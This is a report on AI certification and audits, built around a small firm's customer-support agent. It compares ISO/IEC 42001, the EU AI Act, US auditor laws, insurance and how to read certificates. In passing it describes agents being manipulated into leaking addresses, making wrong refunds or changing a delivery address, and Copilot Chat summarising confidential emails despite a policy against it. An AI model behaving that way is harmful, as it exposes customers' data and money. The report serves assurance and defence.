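A test would answer the retailer's questions about refunds and leaked addresses, while a management audit would show whether anyone at Tarnbrook would notice such problems. If Tarnbrook has $40,000 for outside checks this year, it should probably spend $25,500 on the first round of testing and share the full results with its clients. It can also publish the questionnaire, since much of the evidence Tarnbrook collects for it will be reusable in a later audit.

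That order changes if clients insist on ISO/IEC 42001. Colby advises companies to choose a framework based on their own needs and their customers' requests. With a seven-day initial audit, the certificate would cost Tarnbrook about $23,000 in audit fees over three years, plus the $39,000 of preparation. If a new client brings in $25,000 of profit over that time, Tarnbrook would have to gain three clients because of the certificate to recover the cost.

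The certificate could also save work. Suppose 30 prospective clients a year each send Tarnbrook a security questionnaire that takes 20 hours, and the certificate halves that time. Tarnbrook would save 300 hours, or $22,500 a year, and recover its costs within three years without winning any new clients. But clients may keep sending the whole questionnaire. Tarnbrook can find out before spending anything by asking its next ten prospects which of their questions a certificate would replace.

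### ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows certain standards gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume it meets the matching legal duties unless there is evidence that it doesn't. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), AI Act standards will have this effect once the EU publishes them in its Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard without that status, so being certified to it doesn't give Tarnbrook the presumption.

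This is partly because the requirements themselves differ. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company set the limits, while the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system that ensures compliance with the Act. This includes its rules on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, on monitoring after sale, and on reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A company could satisfy an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor without having a procedure for some of these duties.

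The European standards bodies are writing prEN 18286 to fill this gap. The draft, which went out for public comment in October 2025, turns the Act's article on quality management into requirements that a company can follow and an auditor can check. If the EU cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it will get the presumption of conformity for quality management only. Accuracy, data quality, human oversight and the other technical duties need separate standards. A company with ISO/IEC 42001 in place would have a head start because it already has document control, internal audits and management reviews.

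Under the EU AI Act, the presumption of conformity comes from following a harmonised standard, so a company doesn't strictly need a certificate. For most standalone high-risk systems, the provider can assess conformity itself and sign a declaration. European law thus relies heavily on self-attestation, but regulators can demand the documents and impose fines.

An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, Cooley reports. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to Data Protection Report. Tarnbrook's support agent is probably not high-risk, since customer service isn't on the Act's list. The main requirement for the agent is that shoppers know they are dealing with AI, which doesn't require a certificate.

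### Texas and Colorado

Texas's *H.B. No. 149*, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Texas Legislature, 2025), protects a company from liability for a violation that it discovers through an internal review, provided that it substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework for AI. The act names the generative-AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and allows other frameworks, which may well include ISO/IEC 42001. If so, a certificate would be useful evidence of compliance, but a company that followed the standard without one would have the same protection.

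A company that discovers the violation through testing doesn't need a framework. In Texas, the 2,000 hostile messages that Tarnbrook sends before each release could protect it better than a certificate. Neither is likely to matter much, though, because the act mostly bans intentional abuses, such as building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A leaked address or a mistaken refund would normally fall outside it. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the problem.

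Colorado came closer to offering a direct reward. Its 2024 bill, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024), offered a defence to companies that followed a designated risk framework and took specified steps to find and correct violations. The act never took effect, so anyone who bought a certificate to support that defence never got to use it. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops the mandatory risk programmes and impact assessments and focuses on notices to consumers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, says that following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 is no longer a statutory defence in Colorado.

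Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed in November, in *A view from DC*, that the new act starts on 1 January 2027. Complying with it is not a defence under other laws. The attorney general's office has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" in the early period. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement doesn't bind the office later. The Chamber wants the duties to begin at least a year after the final rules. The act covers decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance, so Tarnbrook's refunds are probably outside it too.

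### From a legal shield to a piece of evidence

Several American bills would create "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), private bodies that a state approves to assess AI. California's Senate Bill 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers substantial legal protection if an IVO certified their model. A court hearing a claim for harm would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise, according to BillTrack50. The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that its sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, planned to return with changes, including to the type of legal protection.

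The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such presumption. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. Companies don't have to hire an IVO, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make them liable. An audit can also count against the company that paid for it. If the report identified a weakness and Tarnbrook did nothing about it, the injured shopper's lawyer would want to show the report to the jury.

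None of this helps Tarnbrook yet, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, and the state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for approving IVOs. The agency should, where practicable, accept audits done for substantially similar purposes, so an existing certificate might eventually save some work. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, unregistered auditors cannot carry out audits needed for compliance with California law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). An ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 audit has a different purpose and might not count as such an audit.

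*SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an earlier draft of the law. Under that draft, a state commission would have written two levels of standard, one for minimum legal compliance and one for systems that substantially exceed it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about every industry that uses AI. The final law has neither the commission nor the two levels.

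Virginia's law only orders a study of the idea, according to Fathom (2026), and Fathom also announced that the Connecticut legislature had passed a voluntary pilot. Bills in Ohio and Minnesota would license IVOs. According to Citizen Portal, a witness told Ohio legislators about a draft provision for the kind of presumption that California dropped. The Ohio bill had not moved past introduction by January 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*.

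Illinois went further and made audits compulsory for the largest developers. Its governor signed the law in July 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that develop the most advanced models. These companies must publish high-level summaries of the audit findings, according to the California committee's analysis. Tarnbrook is far too small to be covered, but the developer that rents it a model may be covered, in which case Tarnbrook can read the summary for free.

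### Should certification limit liability?

Supporters of liability protection point out that courts have little experience of what reasonable care means for an AI agent, so a company that spends heavily on safety can't be sure the spending will count in its favor if somebody sues. According to Axios, Fathom proposed that companies volunteer to meet a heightened standard of care in an area such as children's safety in return for protection from some liability. Specialists could revise the standard faster than a legislature could. The protection would also give companies a reason to do safety work that buyers never see and so wouldn't reward.

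The value of a presumption of reasonable care to certified companies is less clear. In an ordinary American negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so the presumption adds little unless the law demands unusually strong evidence to overcome it or a jury treats the certificate as conclusive. A weak presumption may therefore attract few companies, while a strong one would leave some injured people without compensation.

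The worst problem is that legal protection would weaken certifiers' incentive to be strict. Concern for their reputation normally restrains them, but a legal presumption would be worth the same whichever approved body issued the certificate. Lenient certification would hurt the people harmed by the AI, who have no say in choosing the certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

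Everything then depends on how strictly the state approves and supervises IVOs. California's criteria address the crudest conflict of interest by letting an IVO charge market rates but not make its fee depend on the result. An IVO still has an incentive to please a client that might hire it again. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs that misrepresent their work or lose their independence. Each IVO must file an annual report covering its methods, governance and funding, but not how many companies it failed. BSA, a software industry association that opposed the bill, complained that it sets few objective minimum qualifications for IVOs. That is a fair criticism of the text, though the agency could still set demanding ones.

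A state that wants to offer protection could limit the damage by withdrawing it if the company misled the auditor, changed the system substantially after the audit or ignored a known defect. It could also make a careless certifier share the liability. Shared liability would make certification more expensive and drive some certifiers out of the market, but those that stayed would have a reason to audit more carefully.

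### Procurement and insurance

The Schwartz Reisman Institute group argue that nobody will invest seriously in certification without a clear sign of demand, ideally from governments or otherwise from organisations with large purchasing budgets. Britain signalled demand for Cyber Essentials in 2014, when it began requiring the certificate for some central government contracts. Microsoft does the same for ISO/IEC 42001 by requiring it from certain suppliers. The witness in Ohio expected school systems and healthcare purchasers to be among the first to look for an IVO's mark.

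A buyer can also ask for facts instead of a certification mark. California now requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address risks such as bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, StateScoop reports. Tarnbrook's retailer could ask for the leak rate, the number of distinct attacks used to measure it and the version tested. Small buyers often settle for a mark because checking for one takes less expertise.

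Certificates for older standards do seem to help sales. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) matched nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that ISO 9001 adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales grew faster, than similar non-adopters. As in the ISO 14001 studies, self-selection may explain part of this. For example, a company might get certified because a large customer has just promised it an order.

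Certification can make an organisation eligible for insurance. A British organisation with a turnover below £20 million that certifies its whole business under Cyber Essentials has been able to claim £25,000 of cyber cover. AIUC offers cover for AI agents with its certificate. That cover may become more valuable because Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If Tarnbrook's insurer adopts one, Tarnbrook's general liability policy might not pay when the agent causes harm.

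Tarnbrook should therefore talk to its insurer before it books an audit. A 10% discount on a $40,000 premium would save $4,000 a year, which pays for very little testing. Removing an exclusion could be worth much more to a firm of 60 people, who might all lose their jobs after one large uninsured claim. Tarnbrook should get written confirmation of which certificate, scope and product the insurer will accept.

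### Whether AI labels change trust

Shoppers who talk to Tarnbrook's agent might notice a certification label, though they won't read an audit report. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about a label that shows an AI system has passed an audit. The label increased people's stated trust and willingness to use AI, especially where the stakes were high. In the interviews, it eased worries about privacy more than worries about the AI's performance.

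*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) reported a less favourable result. Seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among those who trusted the organisation behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals based on verification of the system itself, but they understood those seals least. Both studies measured what people said about AI, so Tarnbrook can't infer from either whether a label would change what shoppers do.

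These results do not show whether people would treat a self-declared label differently from an audited one. The closest good evidence is about environmental labels. In *Third-Party Certification, Sponsorship, and Consumers' Ecolabel Use*, Darnall, Ji and Vázquez-Brust (2018) sampled more than 1,200 consumers and found that people who trusted the government or environmental group behind a label did not distinguish between labels with and without third-party certification. Certification seemed to help only with labels from business associations, which people tended to distrust.

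If AI buyers behave like this, a well-known sponsor could attract nearly as much trust with a self-attested label as with an audited one, and would have little commercial reason to pay for audits. A scheme owner could test this by showing buyers the same agent, labelled at random as "self-declared" or "independently tested", and then asking who had checked it. If most buyers can't say, the scheme owner should make the label's wording plainer before adding another tier.

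### How a reward changes the choice of certificate

Anything that makes certificates more valuable will attract more applicants, but it doesn't always lead them to choose weaker ones. Suppose a strict certificate costs $50,000 a year, including the improvements it forces, and a lenient one costs $10,000. Tarnbrook's clients read the reports, so the strict certificate brings in $55,000 of extra profit and the lenient one $8,000. A second company, with less demanding clients, would earn $25,000 from the strict certificate and the same $8,000 from the lenient one. The table shows each company's gain or loss after costs.

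| Situation | Strict | Lenient | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook, no further reward | +$5,000 | −$2,000 | Strict |
| Tarnbrook, $20,000 legal benefit for either | +$25,000 | +$18,000 | Strict |
| Second company, no further reward | −$25,000 | −$2,000 | Neither |
| Second company, $20,000 legal benefit for either | −$5,000 | +$18,000 | Lenient |
| Tarnbrook, clients accept either as equal | +$5,000 | +$45,000 | Lenient |

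The legal benefit doesn't change Tarnbrook's choice, because it adds the same value to both certificates. It does persuade the second company to get certified, but that company picks the lenient certificate. Uptake doubles, which a minister could present as success, even though the only new certificate is a weak one. This may still be an improvement if the second company would otherwise have done nothing, as long as buyers can tell the two certificates apart.

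The last row is more worrying. If Tarnbrook's clients stop reading reports and accept any certificate, a strict certificate no longer earns more than a lenient one. Tarnbrook then saves $40,000 a year by switching to the lenient one, even if everyone at the company would prefer to keep the better audit. A procurement rule that requires only "an AI certification" has the same effect.

Restricting the reward to the strict certificate prevents the switch but can reduce uptake. A $20,000 benefit for the strict certificate alone would leave the second company $5,000 short, so it would again choose neither. That company gains from the strict route only if the benefit exceeds $25,000. A government with less to offer could instead lower the cost, for example by paying for the first round of tests at small firms or by accepting one audit for several purposes.

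## Reading a certificate and judging how much it tells you

Tarnbrook has a commercial reason to pay for a strict certificate only if its clients can tell it from a lenient one. They can do most of the checking with public registers, the certificate itself and a few documents from Tarnbrook.

Some sellers suggest that a certificate lets buyers skip their own review. Aventra Group, a Malaysian technology company, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in an October 2026 press release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Among the Giants* (2026). The company promised that clients could "entirely bypass these multi-month vendor review cycles on day one". The certificate may be genuine, but it can't support that promise, because the auditors didn't examine what each client plans to do with the software.

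### Finding the certificate and its issuer

The retailer should start with a register rather than the logo on Tarnbrook's website. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* recommends IAF CertSearch, a global database of accredited management-system certificates. Each entry lists the certificate's status, standard, scope and locations, the certification body, and the body that accredited it. The database offers a few free searches and can alert users when a certificate's status changes. Its operators want to stop companies from forging certificates, citing expired ones, or passing off unaccredited ones as accredited.

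A missing entry in IAF CertSearch doesn't prove that a certificate is fake. An international rule has required certification bodies to use the database since October 2024, but the German accreditation body, DAkkS, doesn't enforce it. DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns that publishing the data there may be unlawful. The retailer can then check the certification body's own register, such as Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*, which anyone can search by company, certificate number or standard.

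The database also leaves out self-attestations and product certificates. The STAR Registry lists some of these, but its listings last for different periods. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR)*, a listing based on a SOC 2 report expires after one year unless the company renews it, and one based on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate expires after three years.

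The issuer's accreditation has to cover ISO/IEC 42001 specifically. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reported that UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredited its first certifier for that standard, BSI, in November 2025. A certifier could therefore have had UKAS accreditation for ISO 9001 for decades and none for AI management. The retailer should check on the accreditation body's website that the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

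### A true certificate for something else

The scope is the next thing to check, because it can mislead a buyer even when the certificate is genuine and accurate. In BSI's public register, the scope of Microsoft Limited's entry begins "Azure Cloud & AI". The standard is ISO/IEC 27001, so BSI audited how the company manages information security, but a hurried buyer could take this for an AI certificate.

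Similar product names can also mislead buyers about what a certificate covers. In November 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A few months later AWS added Amazon Q Developer to its certificates for ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 27001 and other standards, according to The AWS News Feed's *2025 ISO and CSA STAR certificates now available with four additional services* (2025). EY CertifyPoint did that audit, while Schellman issues the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The claim "Amazon Q is ISO certified" would be partly true, but a buyer of Q Developer would still have to check whether the AI certificate covers it.

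"Microsoft is certified" is imprecise because the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certifications cover specific products. One covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft has announced another for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. Exclusions can also be easy to miss. AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified*, which lists services under its other ISO certificates, includes Amazon Bedrock but excludes Bedrock Marketplace in brackets after the name.

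Some certificates cover the AI a company uses rather than the AI it sells. The certification body LL-C (2026) certified the Danish company Auditdata for "Use of Artificial Intelligence to support software development, operation, and continual improvement" of its products. The scope also covers AI in its consulting services and internal processes. The wording is clear, but a hospital buying an Auditdata product with an AI feature couldn't assume that LL-C had examined how the company manages that feature, and would have to ask.

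A supplier's certificate doesn't pass to its customers either. If Tarnbrook built its agent on Amazon Bedrock, it could truthfully advertise that the agent runs on a certified service, but AWS tells its customers that they are not "automatically certified by association". Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* likewise tells companies that use Copilot and want a certificate to hire an assessor for their own controls and implementation.

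Narrow scopes usually have innocent explanations. The accounting firm BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* describes companies that certify a core set of AI services first and add others later. Schellman finds that clients mostly build the scope around customer-facing systems, because customers ask for the certificate. Still, the retailer has to compare the scope with what it is buying.

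For a system-level certificate, that means going below the product's name. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the agent, tools, model versions and data flows that the audit covered. Suppose the retailer does this for Tarnbrook and finds the following:

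| | What the auditor examined in June | What the retailer would get in December |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The support agent | The support agent |
| Model | The supplier's spring version | The supplier's autumn version |
| Tools | Order look-up and refunds | Order look-up, refunds and changes of delivery address |
| Data | Orders and help pages | Orders, help pages and loyalty-card records |
| Languages | English | English and Portuguese |

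Only the first row matches. A thief could steal a parcel by talking the agent into changing the delivery address, and no tester has tried that. The retailer could ask Tarnbrook to test the new tool, or have it switched off until somebody has tested it.

### What to ask Tarnbrook for

Auditdata's certificate refers to version 02, dated 12 March 2026, of its Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls a company has chosen. LL-C's last audit visit was on 2 April, and the certificate runs to 8 April 2029. A buyer can use the version number and date to ask for the exact statement that the auditor used. The exclusions are the part to read first. If Tarnbrook had excluded the controls on suppliers, for example, the retailer would want to know who checks the rented model.

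The audit report is more useful than the certificate, and some companies share it readily. Microsoft, for example, puts its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and report on a customer portal. In Tarnbrook's report, the retailer should look for nonconformities that are still open, their deadlines, what the auditors sampled and what Tarnbrook withheld from them as confidential. If Tarnbrook won't release the report, it can at least list the nonconformities and what it did about each one. If it refuses to do that too, the retailer has only the certificate to rely on.

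Zeltser would look hardest at AIUC-1's safety and society requirements, because a company can meet some of them with documents alone. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for the results of the latest quarterly retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

The small print on certificates also matters. On an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for AWS, EY CertifyPoint (2024) warns that an audit based on samples can't guarantee how well the company performs. Certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 must have insurance or an equivalent, but according to the rules reproduced by NABCB, this is not product liability cover, so a retailer shouldn't expect the certifier to pay when an AI agent misbehaves.

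### Copilot and the confidential emails

A product can still fail even if its certificate passes all these checks. In March 2025 Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from the certification body Mastermind. Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, reports that the International Accreditation Service had accredited Mastermind and that the certificate's scope named both Copilot and Copilot Chat.

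Organisations can set a policy that keeps Microsoft's Copilot away from emails labelled confidential. In January 2026 the policy stopped working for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and Copilot Chat summarised them. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, blaming a code error, and was rolling out a fix by 10 February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

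How much harm this did is disputed. *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, describes privacy breaches. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see, but conceded that Copilot should have excluded the emails. By Microsoft's account, the failure was less serious than leaking an address to a stranger, but a safeguard that customers had switched on did not work.

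Customers could hardly have expected the 2025 audit to prevent this. Office365ITPros wondered whether the error had always existed or came from a later change, and Microsoft didn't clarify this in its advisory. If the error came later, the auditors had nothing to find in March 2025. If it was already there, a management-system auditor would probably have checked that Microsoft tests its safeguards, without trying each mail folder. EY, which worked with Microsoft before the certification, says it tested Copilot's features against the standard. But ISO/IEC 42001 has no requirement about mail folders, so someone would have had to think of testing Sent Items.

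Readers could expect more of the next audit, which took place in March 2026, a few weeks after the fix. Surveillance audits are supposed to cover complaints, and under ISO/IEC 42006 an audit team must be able to trace signs of serious incidents back to the part of the management system that failed. The March audit recorded no nonconformities or suggestions for improvement, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*.

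The auditors may have done that and been satisfied. Microsoft published its advisory 13 days after the first reports and was rolling out the fix a week later, and the standard requires companies to correct failures, not to avoid them all. The auditors may also have treated the bug as an ordinary security problem, or not have come across it in their sample. The published accounts of the audit don't mention it. But Office365ITPros considered Sent Items an easy place to test because confidential messages end up there, so it is a little surprising that nobody recorded even a suggestion about testing. A large customer would do well to look for the incident in the full report.

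Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* describes the 2026 audit as a surveillance audit, although Microsoft called the result a "recertification", which sounds like a complete new audit. The article's description fits the usual cycle, in which the full renewal comes in the third year. The article also says that the certificate doesn't cover the state of a customer's own files, permissions or agents.

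A customer could have caught the bug with a small test. Office365ITPros wrote an email about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it confidential and asked Copilot about the project. By then the fix had arrived, so Copilot found the email but declined to reveal its contents. Any customer could repeat this test in every folder each month. The case suggests that buyers should themselves test the few safeguards they most depend on, though one case can't show whether certified products fail more or less often than others.

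### A year is a long time for a model

Between the two audits, Copilot added Anthropic's Claude to what had been an OpenAI-only set of models, according to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again*. GPT-5 became the default, and Microsoft added Copilot Studio to the certified scope. Smaller changes are much more frequent. Microsoft (2026) published one set of release notes for the two weeks from 7 to 21 April, and at that rate it would publish 26 sets between yearly audits.

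The certificate in Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* covers the Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce (the company's product for building agents) and Slack AI from September 2025 to September 2028. It may remain sound for all three years if the company keeps managing AI properly, but it doesn't describe the agents Salesforce will be selling in 2028.

Tarnbrook made 40 changes to its agent last year. If each change has a 1% chance of introducing a serious defect that nobody at Tarnbrook notices, the chance of at least one such defect by the end of the year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With quarterly tests and ten changes between them, the chance just before the next test is about 10%, provided that each test finds whatever the changes broke.

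Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest different checks for things that change at different speeds: periodic deep examinations of governance and safety culture, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of what the system does. A scheme for agents like Tarnbrook's could apply this by letting part of a certificate lapse early:

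| Event | What should lapse until somebody rechecks it |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | All test results |
| The agent gets a new tool or data source | Results for the harm it could do |
| Tarnbrook removes or loosens a safeguard | Results for the attacks it was meant to stop |
| A serious incident occurs | The finding that the incident calls into question |
| Tarnbrook misses a scheduled test | The whole system-level certificate |

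If the rules are too strict, though, the certificate could be invalid for most of the year. Suspending it for a week after each of 40 changes a year would leave it out of force for up to 40 weeks. A quick automated test is more practical for small changes. A test with 5,000 fresh messages costs $100 at two cents a message, so Tarnbrook could test all 40 changes for $4,000 a year. It would do a full retest only for a new model or a new tool.

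The scheme owner also has to decide who judges whether a change is small. Tarnbrook would prefer not to pay for a retest, so the triggers should be facts that are hard to dispute, such as a new model version or a new permission. Even then, a supplier might alter the rented model without telling anyone. Sending the agent the same few hundred messages every day and checking for sudden differences in its replies would catch some of these changes.

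Certification bodies can already suspend or narrow a certificate, but they first have to learn about the change. The retailer doesn't have to wait for them, because its contract can require Tarnbrook to give notice before it changes the model or tools, share the new test results, and switch off refunds if the results get worse.

### How far a pass should change your mind

Suppose 1,000 vendors of support agents apply for a certificate. Of these, 200 have a serious defect, and 95% of the other 800 pass. All rates in this calculation are assumptions.

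Suppose a retailer is considering 1,000 vendors, 20% of which have a serious defect, and a third-party audit passes 95% of the sound vendors and 40% of the defective ones. Then 760 sound vendors and 80 defective ones get the certificate, so a certified vendor has about a 9.5% chance of having a serious defect (80 out of 840), less than half the original 20%. If a self-attestation passes the same 760 sound vendors but 90% of the defective ones, 180 defective vendors get the certificate. The chance of a defect is then about 19%, so the retailer has learned almost nothing from the certificate.

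A failed audit would be more informative than a pass, but buyers rarely see failures. Of the 160 vendors that fail the audit, 120 (75%) are defective.

Not every vendor applies, so the applicants may be better or worse than the market as a whole. The next table shows the chance of a defect after a pass in each case.

| Applicants with a serious defect (assumed) | After a self-attestation | After an audit |
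|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 19% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 29% | 15% |

In the bottom row, weak vendors are more likely to apply, as they seem to have been with TRUSTe's privacy seal. A vendor with the self-attested mark has a 29% chance of a defect, so a retailer that insists on the mark does worse than one that picks a vendor at random. If 400 of the 1,000 vendors apply, only about 15% of those without the mark are defective. The audit still helps, but it leaves a higher risk than it did among average applicants.

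Cheap schemes do better in the top row, where a self-attestation that attracts mainly careful vendors leaves the same 9.5% risk as an audit of average vendors. As with Cyber Essentials, though, that advantage may not last if large clients demand the mark.

The pass rates to use also depend on the defect. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit might pass 40% of the vendors that have no proper release procedure, but 85% of those whose agent leaks addresses, because the auditor doesn't test for leaks. A pass would then lower the risk of leaks only from 20% to about 18%. A retailer worried about both problems should do a separate calculation for each.

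Whether a drop in risk matters depends on the decision. Suppose the agent would save the retailer $30,000, and a serious defect would cost it $200,000. At a 20% risk the expected loss is $40,000, so the retailer shouldn't buy. The self-attestation reduces the expected loss to about $38,000, which is still more than the saving, but the audit reduces it to about $19,000, so buying becomes worthwhile. If the retailer then runs a trial that catches half of the remaining defective vendors and never rejects a sound one, the risk falls to 5% and the expected loss to $10,000.

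### Replacing the assumptions with data

The 20% would be the easiest rate to measure. A researcher could draw a random sample of vendors, certified or not, and, with their permission, give their agents the same test. Comparing the results for applicants and non-applicants would show which vendors the scheme attracts. Only scheme owners can provide the complete list of applicants, including the companies that failed.

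The share of defective vendors that pass is harder to measure, because somebody has to know about the defects independently of the audit. Energy Star approved 75% of GAO's invented products, but those were appliances and the programme hardly checked them. The Gujarat study's 29% can't be used directly, because it is the share of all audits that were false passes, not the share of polluting plants that passed. The second share must be higher unless every plant was over the limit.

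Ordinary AI audits won't soon provide enough data to estimate how often defective applicants pass. If the pass rate were 40%, researchers would need roughly 100 defective applicants to estimate it to within about ten percentage points. If one applicant in five is defective, they would have to test 500 applicants. Aventra put the number of organisations with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at fewer than 400 worldwide, though it gave no source.

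A scheme owner could get an answer sooner by planting defects. It could prepare the records of an imaginary company and a working agent with ten known faults, then have every approved auditor examine them. Testing laboratories already do something similar when an organiser sends them all the same sample. The auditors would know it was an exercise and would probably try harder than usual, so the results would show how much they can find at their best. Measuring their usual performance would require fake applicants, like GAO's.

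Somebody has to pay for checking whether certificates are reliable, and neither vendors nor auditors gain much from learning that one is weak. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of the quality of audits and auditors. Insurers have the clearest interest, since they could compare insurance claims from certified and uncertified vendors and set premiums accordingly.
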